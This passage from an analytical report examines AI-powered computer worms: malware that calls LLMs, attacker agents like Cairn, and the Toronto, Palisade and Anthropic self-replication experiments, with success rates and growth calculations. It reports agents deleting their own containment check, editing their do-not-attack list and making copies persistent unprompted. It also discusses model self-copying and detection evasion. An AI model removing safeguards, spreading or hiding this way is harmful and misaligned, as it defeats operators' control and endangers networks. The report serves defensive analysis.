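This works well even on a program that keeps rewriting itself. PROMPTFLUX instructs Gemini to include the same key and decoy program in every new version, along with instructions for the next rewrite. The copies can therefore look different but still contain material that links them, though an author could disguise this material too.

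A model provider's address or a prompt is weaker evidence than a worm's own code, because many legitimate programs contact the same providers. HONESTCUE's prompts would look harmless on their own, since plenty of ordinary software downloads and runs files. Some malware also contains text intended to mislead analysts' AI tools. Google found such text in FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

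### Agents in real break-ins

During 2026 attackers also began to use agents that can revise a plan. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found several groups had used open-source security-testing tools to attack real victims. These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on how the target responds. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other fields.

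Cairn, another of these tools, is unrelated to Cisco's toolkit. A person gives it a target and an objective, and it directs several AI agents that examine the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 control panels that attackers had apparently left open to the internet. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups have used the tool against more than 100 organizations. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026) reports that Cairn broke into some of its targets autonomously.

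Google found a program named exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The program compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. This leaves owners less time to install a patch. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in September Google had not yet seen attackers do the same with flaws that nobody had patched.

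These agents come much closer to deliberation than LAMEHUG did, but their results are uneven. Markovic reports that defenders now face large numbers of AI-written exploits that do not work.

These agents also attack from machines that their operators control. The number of attacks depends on how many agents the operators run, because a victim's computer does not run a new copy of the agent that looks for more victims. PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself but did not study its targets. Cairn does study them, but it leaves out copying. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic, no complete malicious program did both.

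Google says the new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A worm that deliberates might do the opposite, giving up speed to stay hidden. The attackers were probably comparing the agents with people, who are slower. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, attackers took over a cloud server and then planned, built and ran a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours. Google expects later tools to be stealthier, but an agent that stayed hidden by making fewer attempts would lose some of the speed that led these attackers to use it.

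## The Toronto experiment: a worm that reasons about each target

The agent that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 studied its targets and copied itself to new machines, though only in a laboratory. The team came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. In a week on an isolated network of 33 machines, the agent took over 23 on average and copied itself to 20. It faced no defences. The number of copies rose at a fairly steady rate at first instead of doubling at regular intervals.

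### How the agent works

The agent combines a language model with a large amount of ordinary code. The model is an open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers have not named it, and they gave it no further training.

A model this small makes many mistakes during a long attack, such as repeating failed methods, losing track of passwords it found earlier and writing faulty code. The ordinary code compensates by dividing the attack into stages: finding machines, examining one, getting in, gaining administrator rights and copying the agent across. It gives the model only the information and tools needed for each stage, and checks that the stage has succeeded before starting the next.

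Within a stage, the agent repeats a cycle of separate calls to the model. One call produces a plan, and another checks it against the record of earlier attempts and removes whatever has already failed. The agent then carries out one action, summarizes the result and judges whether it is making progress. After several failures, it tries another possible weakness. When it runs out of steps, it abandons the machine and chooses another.

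Fixed code also does much of the routine work. The model made so many errors when installing copies of the agent that the researchers gave it prepared tools, and it improvises only when a tool fails. The agent can also consult a library of attack guidance and a store of published information about flaws. Guan and colleagues report no comparison with a scripted worm that carries exploits for the same flaws, so the experiment does not show how many machines the agent took that such a worm could not have.

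The copies cooperate. Each one skips machines that already have a copy and reserves a target before attacking it, so that two copies never work on the same machine at once. A copy that finds a password adds it to a store that all the others can use. A copy on a machine without a suitable GPU sends its requests to a machine that has one.

### The test network

The 33 virtual machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness that attackers commonly exploit, such as an unpatched flaw, a bad setting or a reused password. Every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus, firewall or intrusion-detection software that might have stopped the agent.

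The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. Every run began with one copy of the worm that had no information about the network. In ten of the runs, a set-up error made one of the machines impossible to take over.

The agent hardly had to search for targets on this network because nearly every machine it found was vulnerable. Code Red, by contrast, needed an average of 11,930 random scans to reach a vulnerable machine. The experiment therefore measures how long the agent takes to break in and copy itself, but excludes the time an agent on a real network would spend on machines it cannot break into.

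### Results

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified per run | 31.3 |
| Machines taken per run, with administrator rights | 23.1 |
| Machines copied to per run | 20.4 |
| Attempts that identified the flaw | 82% |
| Exploitation attempts that succeeded | 44% |
| Copying attempts that succeeded on machines taken | 88% |

Guan and colleagues say the agent exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of flaws identified. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated the 73.8 percent figure as a share of the network. The corresponding figure for copying, 61.8 percent, is correct.

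The 44 percent also needs care. The paper's counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 percent. The two figures would roughly agree if the 44 percent covered only attempts in which the agent had already identified the right flaw. (The 337 successes also come to 22.5 machines a run, slightly below the stated average of 23.1.)

In two thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent had found the flaw and chosen a suitable technique, but its attack code was faulty or incomplete, or it had set up a tool incorrectly. In another quarter, it knew what kind of flaw to look for but could not find its exact location. These failures should become less common as models get better at writing code.

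The agent's success rate varied widely between machines. It took over one Linux server on the first attempt in all 15 runs. It made 222 attempts, more than a fifth of the total, on four machines with flawed web applications, and succeeded only ten times.

### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The agent took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent, higher than its overall rate. It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on two flaws in Linux and 13 of 27 on a flaw in notebook software for programmers.

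The agent did not discover these flaws. For the two Linux flaws, it had a document of public instructions for exploiting them, and its task was to make the instructions work on a particular machine. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the worm could read new advisories online in real time. But the test network had no internet connection, so the agent used information the researchers had stored locally.

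A worm outside the laboratory would have to fetch such information itself or receive it from its author. Fetching it would be easier than fetching updates was for Conficker, because the advisories are on ordinary public websites that defenders cannot simply block.

### Five days to reach half the network

The agent took about five days to reach half the network, a rate of about 3.3 machines a day. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as linear at first and slower later, when mostly difficult machines remained.

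A worm that spreads exponentially from one machine to 16 in five days doubles every 30 hours. If it instead adds 3.3 machines a day, the first doubling takes about 7 hours, and the next three take about 15, 29 and 58 hours. This growth has no single doubling time, and projecting the first day's doublings forward would greatly overestimate the later spread.

The standard growth model assumes that every new copy adds to the attack at the same rate as the old ones. This fails if the copies share a fixed supply of computing power. Suppose that all the copies together can make C calls to the model per hour, that an attempt takes c calls, and that a share p of attempts produces a new copy. Then the number of infected machines, I, grows at the rate

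dI/dt = p C / c.

The right-hand side does not contain I, so growth is linear. Twice as many copies, each working at half the speed, make the same total number of attempts per day. The runs roughly fit this formula. The agents made about 66 attempts in a week, or 9.5 a day, and about 30 percent of them produced a new copy, or a little under three new copies a day.

Growth becomes exponential again if infected machines add computing power. If a share g of them have a suitable GPU and each GPU can handle r calls an hour, then C = g r I and the growth rate is K = p g r / c. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, so g would be about 0.15 and the agent would grow roughly a seventh as fast as it could if every machine could run the model.

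The main runs could not show this effect because all 15 ran simultaneously and shared a pool of 30 GPUs. Each run could make about ten requests at a time, however many machines the agent had taken. Taking a machine that was supposed to have a GPU therefore gave the agent no extra computing power.

This limit alone probably does not explain the early linear growth. If each copy sent one request at a time, the first ten copies would not have had to share, and their number could have grown exponentially. Other limits may have applied sooner. All requests passed through a chain of earlier copies to the first machine, which may have caused delays. The agents also took the easy machines early and then spent more attempts on hard ones, which lowered p. Averaging 15 runs can also make growth look smoother than it was in any one run.

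The small network also limited the worm's growth. Because copies reserve their targets, the number working at once can't exceed the number of machines left to attack. By the end of an average run there were about 21 copies, including the first, and only 13 targets, so at least eight copies were idle. In a larger network they would have had more targets, and growth might have continued for longer.

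Guan and colleagues warn that the shared pool may make their times unrealistically short. Each run could make ten simultaneous requests from the beginning, more than an attacker starting with one GPU could have made. The older of the two GPU types in the pool could handle about three. But on a network with many GPUs, the agent might speed up as it spread. The five days are therefore a poor guide to its speed on a network with different hardware.

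If the number of copies rose steadily for five days and more slowly after that, the copies ran for a combined total of roughly 85 days per run, or about four days for each new copy. That includes time when copies had no target and time spent on failed attempts. Palisade's agent, which had simpler targets, needed 54 minutes per infection.

### The separate test of copying the model

Since the main runs relied on the shared pool, the researchers separately tested whether the agent could set up its own model on a machine with a GPU. They gave it administrator access to the five machines, so it didn't need to break in. It installed and started a working model in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). When it only had to start a copy of itself that used a model elsewhere, it succeeded in 30 of 32.

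The results support the claim that the worm can both spread and supply its own computing power, but no single run demonstrated the whole process. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies can switch to another machine's model if they lose the one they are using. The main runs did not test whether the remaining copies could carry on without the first machine, because every request passed through it.

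### Repeated attempts and shared passwords

Most of the agent's attempts failed, but different copies kept attacking the same machines. Each new attempt starts with fresh reasoning and may follow a different route. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67 percent. The agent took over one Linux server in 9 of the 15 runs, even though only 9 of its 44 attempts there succeeded.

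The agent succeeded once in 54 attempts on the hardest machine. At that rate, it would need about 37 more attempts for an even chance of another success. An agent left undisturbed for months might therefore take over machines that had resisted it for a week. A conventional worm gains nothing by rerunning the same exploit on a patched machine. But repeated attempts also leave more evidence, and some fail because an earlier attempt made the target's software unresponsive, which the owner may notice.

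A worm that reasons slowly can still spread fast if it finds passwords. In one run, the researchers accidentally included a file with administrator passwords for the whole test network. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its copies, which then spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one. It still had the passwords, passed them to its new copies, and spread through the network a second time.

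Guan and colleagues excluded this run from their results, but it is the only one that shows what happens after someone tries to remove the worm. Stopping nearly all the copies was not enough to remove it while the passwords still worked. Changing the passwords would have forced the surviving copy back to its slower methods.

### Changes the agent made by itself

The agent sometimes got around obstacles that the researchers had not planned. Each copy checked at start-up that it was inside the test environment and quit if it was not. The check malfunctioned on two operating systems, so copies there quit by mistake. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the code, deleted it and successfully launched a new copy. The agent also removed addresses from a list of machines it was not supposed to attack. It could not reach the outer barriers around the network, which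 kept it contained.

The Toronto agent found and removed a check that was stopping its own copies, which is some evidence that a reasoning worm could have found WannaCry's kill switch. But the Toronto agent had an easier task, because each failed copy produced an error message and the parent was still running on another machine to read it. WannaCry's copies quit without leaving an error, and each one acted alone.

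In two runs the agent also made its copies harder to remove. In one, it registered a copy with the machine's service manager, so that the machine would restart the copy if somebody stopped it. In the other, it scheduled a task to relaunch the copy at intervals, and the copy came back after its original process had ended. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and the researchers removed these changes when they found them. Slammer and Mirai disappeared when a machine was restarted, so copies protected in this way could last significantly longer. Two cases are too few to show how often an agent would protect its copies.

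### Is one patch no longer enough?

Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, said no single software fix would protect devices from the worm, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). The results support this, although the network's design made this outcome likely. Almost every machine had a different weakness, so patching one flaw would have protected one of the 33 machines. Real organizations often run the same software on many machines, and a single patch then protects all the machines that depend on that software.

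According to the researchers' list of weaknesses, the planned route to administrator rights used a published software flaw on 15 of the machines. On the other 18, it used only weaknesses that no vendor's patch would correct, such as bad settings, weak passwords and mistakes in custom-made software. Those 18 machines account for 178 of the 337 successes, or about 12 per run. If their success rates had stayed the same, the agent would still have taken about 12 machines in a week on a network with every available patch installed.

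No single fix stops this worm, but some other measures would have closed several routes at once. Reused passwords were part of the planned route on eight machines, so a rule against reusing them would have obstructed the agent on all eight.

Papernot also told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that defence would require "a perfectly secure system". The experiment does not support that, since an average of about 13 machines had no copy of the worm after a week, even without any defences. Defenders can also limit an outbreak by removing copies faster than the worm makes new ones, even if some machines remain vulnerable.

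Conficker, NotPetya and Mirai could already use passwords to get into machines that had no flaw to patch. The Toronto agent can also use weaknesses that its author did not choose in advance. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Papernot gives the example of an old laptop that would not be worth a human attacker's time but could now serve as a base for attacking something more valuable. Fast worms also attacked machines regardless of their value, but they could use such a laptop only if it had a weakness they were written to exploit.

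### How much time slow spread gives defenders

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's slowness gives defenders longer to detect it and respond, though they expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve. A machine's owner has days to react, rather than the minutes Slammer allowed, but has to do more than install one patch.

After the first Code Red outbreak, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day. At that rate, five days of patching would make little difference. But Postman's staff cut off the Shai-Hulud worm's access within half an hour of receiving reports. A team that fast could isolate machines long before the agent had spread to half a network.

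The agent left many signs that defenders could have noticed. It opened connections on unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same credentials on one machine after another. It also made about 44 failed attempts per run, or six a day, on a network of only 33 machines. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* points out that modern security software could have detected these failures. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, similarly told The New York Times that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" in ways that can set off defences.

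### The missing test of stealth

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the agent no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, and it did not encrypt its communications. They wanted to avoid building something a criminal could use. They stress that the agent left traces because of this choice, and that an attacker could direct the same reasoning towards avoiding detection.

That is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence of how well it would work. An agent that tried to hide would have to work out what defenders could see, make fewer attempts and perhaps abandon targets where an attempt might attract attention. This would take more model calls and slow the spread further. The agent might also misjudge the risk of detection, as it often misjudged flaws. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls the experiment "stronger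 evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation", and argues that segmentation, isolation, patching and revoking credentials would still interrupt the worm's spread.

The worm did not try to hide, and the network had no defences. These two conditions affect the results in opposite ways. A worm that hid would probably survive longer than this one in a monitored network, but monitoring would probably have stopped many of the attempts that succeeded here. No run included both stealth and defences, so it is unclear which effect would be larger. The experiment was also limited to seven days. Apart from the accidental second wave, it shows how the agent spreads when nobody tries to remove it and does not measure persistence.

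### Outside reactions and follow-up

Security specialists disagreed mainly about how far the laboratory result applies to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that monitoring, login barriers and everyday friction in companies could change the outcome dramatically. O'Reilly also expected defenders to notice the large model files moving between machines, at least until models become smaller. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that inconsistent configurations and old systems make real networks harder to cross. Mike Wilkes of Aikido pointed out in the same article that those conditions can also create the weaknesses that the agent uses.

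Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, was more alarmed and considered the result more important than Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The Toronto agent needed only a small model that anyone could download, so no company could cut off its access. David Lie, a Toronto professor who commented on the paper before publication, noted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* that defenders can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses.

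Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiment. The paper omits the model's name, most of the tools and parts of the agent's design, and the researchers do not plan to release the code to the public. They were arranging for approved researchers to apply for access to the code, and they intended to publish the test network. Other groups could then add defences to the network, or run a scripted worm on the same 33 machines and see how many it took over.

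## Copying a model or calling one remotely: the Palisade and Anthropic experiments

A worm that reasons about its targets needs a language model for every attack. It can carry the model's weights to each machine it infects or send requests to a model running elsewhere. The Toronto agent relied on a shared pool of GPUs in its main runs and set up its own model only in a separate test. Two other experiments in 2026 tested whether copies could run a model themselves. In May, Palisade Research used servers with powerful GPUs, and in October, Anthropic used TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

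### How much data a worm has to send

The size of a model file depends on the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually publish models at 8 or 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them to 4 bits, which makes them somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 26 billion × 4 / 8 = 13 billion bytes, or 13 gigabytes, about 32 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Sending it over a connection of 100 million bits a second would take about 17 minutes.

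The largest models are far bigger, some with more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes, which would take 56 hours to send over the same connection.

Calling a remote model requires much less data transfer than copying one, because only text crosses the network. The table's figures for remote calls are based on an assumed 300 calls per attack and 10,000 tokens per call. A token is a word or part of a word, about four bytes of English text. The table also includes an agent that copies only its instructions and notes, with an assumed size of 100 kilobytes.

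| What the worm sends | Size | Time at 100 million bits a second | Multiple of Slammer's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 |
| Instructions and notes | 100 kilobytes | 8 milliseconds | 250 |
| Remote calls for one target | 12 megabytes | 1 second | 30,000 |
| Model with 26 billion parameters | 13 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 32 million |
| Largest model in Palisade's tests | 119 gigabytes | 2 hours 39 minutes | 295 million |
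| Model with 5 trillion parameters | 2.5 terabytes | 56 hours | 6 billion |

An infected machine cannot make copies faster than it can send them. If nothing else slowed it down, a worm carrying the 13-gigabyte model could double every 17 minutes, slightly faster than Code Red, whose fitted growth rate implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. With the 2.5-terabyte model, it could double only every 56 hours. Sending to several targets at once would not help, because the transfers would share one connection. Home connections tend to upload more slowly than they download, and at 20 million bits a second, sending the 13-gigabyte model would take 87 minutes.

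Memory is a bigger obstacle than transfer time for the largest models. A 2.5-terabyte model would need at least 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so almost all of the worm's possible hosts would be in data centres.

Copying a model would rarely use less data than calling one remotely. At 12 megabytes per target, a copy of the worm would have to attack more than a thousand machines before its remote calls used as much data as copying a 13-gigabyte model. The main reason to copy the model is that no provider can then cut the worm off by closing its account.

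### Copying instructions without a model

An agent can also copy only the files that determine how it behaves, such as its instructions, its notes and a small program that connects them to a hosted model. Such an agent is called a "personality self-replicator". Almost any computer with an internet connection could run one, and copying it takes a fraction of a second. A copy that loses access to one model provider could switch to another, but a different model might follow the same instructions differently or refuse them.

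These files can also include notes from earlier copies. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Such notes add almost nothing to the data a worm sends, whether or not it also sends its model's weights. A worm that passed them on could do much of its reasoning about a type of device once and reuse the result.

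### Palisade's success rates

Earlier experiments had shown that a model could copy itself to a machine it already had access to. In a 2025 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, an agent did so in 70 percent of attempts. Palisade's agents had to break in first. Each target ran a web application with a single flaw, and exploiting that flaw led to a login for the server. The agent then had to copy the model across, install the software to run it and check that it answered requests.

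Agents based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Agents based on Claude and GPT models could not, because those weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed a copy of the largest Qwen model instead. The number after the version in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Gained administrator access | Installed a working model |
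|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

These rates exclude runs where the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it installed a working model in only 7 percent of all runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for a worm that someone releases on purpose, since anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

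Installing the model was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained administrator access in all 36 of its runs but left a working model behind in only two. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out or to agents that ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent that called a remote model could have skipped this step. On these targets, carrying a model made a worm less reliable as well as slower, though breaking in would also have been harder on better-protected targets.

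Small models improved quickly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 13 percent of its runs, while its predecessor of the same size never did. Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size and needed one GPU instead of two. But the samples are small, and the researchers used different agent software for the largest Qwen model, so the comparison is not exact.

### The chain across four countries

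In most of these runs, the attacker and the target were isolated environments on the same server, so the weights did not cross the internet. To test copying over longer distances, Palisade set up machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each target with a different flaw. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the one in India. This chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

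The chain shows that copies can make further copies, but the run was probably lucky. If each step had the 33 percent chance of success that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the main tests, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. A real worm would not need three successes in a row, because a copy that failed could try again or choose another target.

Palisade also tested later steps separately with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, starting each from a copy that an agent had installed. The success rate was 19 percent at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. This decline does not show that copies became less capable, because the targets changed from step to step. All the copies had the same weights, although each agent set up its copy differently.

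Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. A worm using this method would need to send only its small program and the name of a model, and each new machine would download the weights over its own connection. The worm would depend on a public website while it spread, but an installed copy could keep working if the website removed the file.

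### The estimate of 13,000 copies

Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade published a simulator that lets users set the number of targets, network speed, success rate and duration. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator produces about 13,000 copies in 12 hours when it uses the results for Claude Opus and assumes unlimited targets. The researchers call this an upper limit, and the figure does not appear in their paper.

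Growth from one copy to 13,000 takes log2(13,000), or about 13.7, doublings. Spread over 12 hours, that is one doubling every 53 minutes. A simple calculation gives nearly the same total. If every copy attacks one new target per round and succeeds with probability p, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p each round, so after n rounds there are

(1 + p)^n copies.

With p = 0.81 and 16 rounds of 45 minutes, the result is about 13,300.

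The total number of copies depends heavily on the success rate. With the same 45-minute rounds, Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent success rate would give about 96 copies after 12 hours, doubling every 1 hour 49 minutes. The 6 percent rate from the third step would give only two or three copies, doubling about every nine hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 could not have produced this growth by copying weights, because it installed a Qwen model rather than itself. After the first infection, Qwen would have carried out the attacks, probably at its own success rate. To keep the 81 percent success rate, every copy would have had to call Claude remotely, and Claude's provider could have blocked their access.

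The assumption of unlimited targets is even less realistic. Air and colleagues say few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and they expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding ones that are both reachable and exploitable. Their agents did not have to find such servers.

### A model spread over 15 TV boxes

Anthropic's experiment addressed this shortage of hosts by using cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could run and spread on consumer devices. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

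A single TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a larger model, so the researchers divided one among 15 boxes. Nolan identifies the model as a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Each box ran one piece of the model, and the boxes worked together to produce each token. At 4 bits per parameter, each box's share would be slightly less than a gigabyte.

Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the boxes cost about $825 altogether and produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-word page, or roughly 670 tokens, takes almost half an hour.

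Home networks rarely contain 15 such boxes, so a worm would probably have to divide its model among several households. If each of the 15 transfers between boxes took 30 milliseconds, they would add only 0.45 seconds, or about a sixth, to the time per token. But the boxes would have to connect to each other through home routers, which usually block incoming connections.

### The test with eight devices

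In a separate test, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed a worm on one. The worm had to find the other devices, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be from about 30 to 99 percent.

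Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Small differences in reliability have a large effect on a long task. If copying to a new device takes ten steps and a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each, it finishes all ten only 35 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, it finishes 74 percent of the time.

The TV-box test showed that Gemma could run on the cheap hardware, and the eight-device test showed that GLM-5.2 could complete the replication, but no model in these tests did both, as a worm would have to.

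### The forecasts

Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The forecast will be correct if a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete the eight-device test by then. Palisade's results for successive Qwen models make rapid improvement plausible, but progress could still slow, especially on tasks where many steps have to succeed in a row.

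Better models would not make the TV boxes any faster. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to have a doubling time of days, and a rough calculation shows why. If an attack took 300 calls and each produced 300 tokens, the total would be 90,000 tokens. At 0.39 tokens a second, generating them would take 64 hours, or 2.7 days, not counting the time needed to read the prompts or copy the files. Copying the 13-gigabyte model over a slow home connection would take only an hour and a half.

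The group of 15 boxes would grow even more slowly, because it would have to take over 15 more boxes to run a second copy of the model. At 2.7 days each, that would take about 40 days. To double within days, such a worm would need to use a model that fitted on fewer boxes or reuse what it had learned. Once it had worked out how to get into one kind of TV box, it could infect identical ones with a short script and spread much more like Mirai.

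### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic had engineered its experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the target devices required no login, the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and Anthropic's own testing software launched them.

The missing login limits how far the results apply to real devices. Anthropic acknowledged it, and according to Saxton the researchers therefore regard the results as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Similar openings exist on real devices, and Kimwolf spread through one of them, an exposed debugging service. But a worm would first have to get past home routers, as Kimwolf's operators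 did.

The instruction to spread is a weaker objection if the concern is a worm that someone releases deliberately, because a criminal would give the same order. It is a stronger objection to the idea that AI systems might start to spread on their own. Palisade's agents were also told to break in and copy a model, and Air and colleagues say they measured only whether a model could do this, not whether it would try unprompted. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

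Kurtzer's point about the testing software matters most if that software launched every copy, because a worm has to start its own copies, as Palisade's agents did in the four-country chain. If the software launched only the original program, it did just what any attacker would do.

Ars Technica's report, which IPv6.net reposted as *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), says the experiment revealed significant obstacles to building such a worm but still gives reason for concern about new kinds of worms.

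### Conspicuous traffic

Experts critical of Palisade's experiment, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, point out that an agent moving hundreds of gigabytes across a network would be easy to notice, and that the largest models need too many resources to copy themselves.

Air and colleagues agree that large transfers, heavy GPU use and new model servers are detectable in principle. They argue that detection would be difficult in practice, because companies that run AI models routinely move large files and the agents they tested transferred and set up the models in different ways. They also point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. However, that median covers many kinds of intrusion, and most intruders do not send 119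 gigabytes to each machine they enter.

The traffic would be more conspicuous on some hosts than on others. A server with several GPUs may receive model files every week, so another would attract little attention. An office computer that suddenly sent 13 gigabytes to a colleague's machine would stand out. A TV box could download that much without looking unusual, since a few hours of high-definition video use as much data. But each infected box would also have to send the model on, and TV boxes rarely need to send large files. If each new box downloaded the weights from a public website instead, infected boxes would not have to send them.

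Remote calls are harder to detect by the amount of data transferred. A few minutes of web browsing often uses more than the 12 megabytes of text per target in the table. Defenders would have to look for the provider's address, which many legitimate programs also contact, or for an unusual pattern of requests.

### Removing a worm that carries its model

Zhou and Freeman warn that their hypothetical worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. Defenders would have to find and clean the copies one by one.

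A model divided among weak devices loses part of this advantage because it stops if any piece is missing. If each of 15 boxes is on and connected 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46 percent of the time. Restarting one box or blocking its connection would interrupt the whole group until the worm restored or replaced the missing piece.

The worm could store each piece of the model on two machines instead of one. The complete model would then be available 96 percent of the time, but it would need 30 machines instead of 15. If each working model infected new machines at the same rate as before, the worm would take twice as long to add another model.

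## AI agents that write conventional fast worms

An AI agent can find a flaw, write the exploit and test the code before release, then leave the spreading to a small program that follows fixed rules and neither contains nor calls a language model. The growth rate K measures only the spread after release, so a month of preparation does not lengthen the doubling time. The released copies could be as small and fast as Slammer, and could run on machines far too weak for a language model.

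### A list of targets prepared in advance

Preparation can make a worm faster. Much of a randomly scanning worm's time goes to infecting its first few thousand machines. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues described a "Warhol worm" that skips most of this phase. Before releasing it, the attacker collects the addresses of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets. Each copy works through its list and passes half of what remains to every machine it infects, so the copies do not repeat each other's work. Even if only 10 to 20 percent of the listed machines were vulnerable, the researchers expected the worm to finish the list in seconds.

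They simulated three worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. The time for the slowest worm in the table comes from the curve they fitted to its spread.

| Simulated worm | Scans per second | Time to infect 99.99% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random scanning, similar to Code Red | 10 | About 9 hours |
| Faster random scanning | 100 | Under an hour |
| Warhol worm | 100 | About 15 minutes |

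In the growth model, K is about 25 per hour at 100 scans a second. A randomly scanning worm that starts on one machine needs 22 minutes to infect 10,000 machines, 30 minutes to infect half the pool and 52 minutes to infect 99.99 percent. If the list lets it start with 10,000 infected machines, it saves the first 22 minutes and reaches 99.99 percent in 30. The Warhol worm halves that time because its copies divide up the address space instead of choosing addresses at random. A copy that keeps meeting infected machines stops scanning.

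Staniford and colleagues also considered a "flash worm", whose address list includes nearly every server that runs the targeted software. They estimated, without simulating it, that it could infect almost all vulnerable servers in less than 30 seconds. The addresses of all 12.6 million web servers then online would have fit in 48 megabytes. If each copy infected ten others, the worm could reach three million vulnerable servers in seven rounds. They warned that the copies might interfere with each other, as copies of Slammer did a year later.

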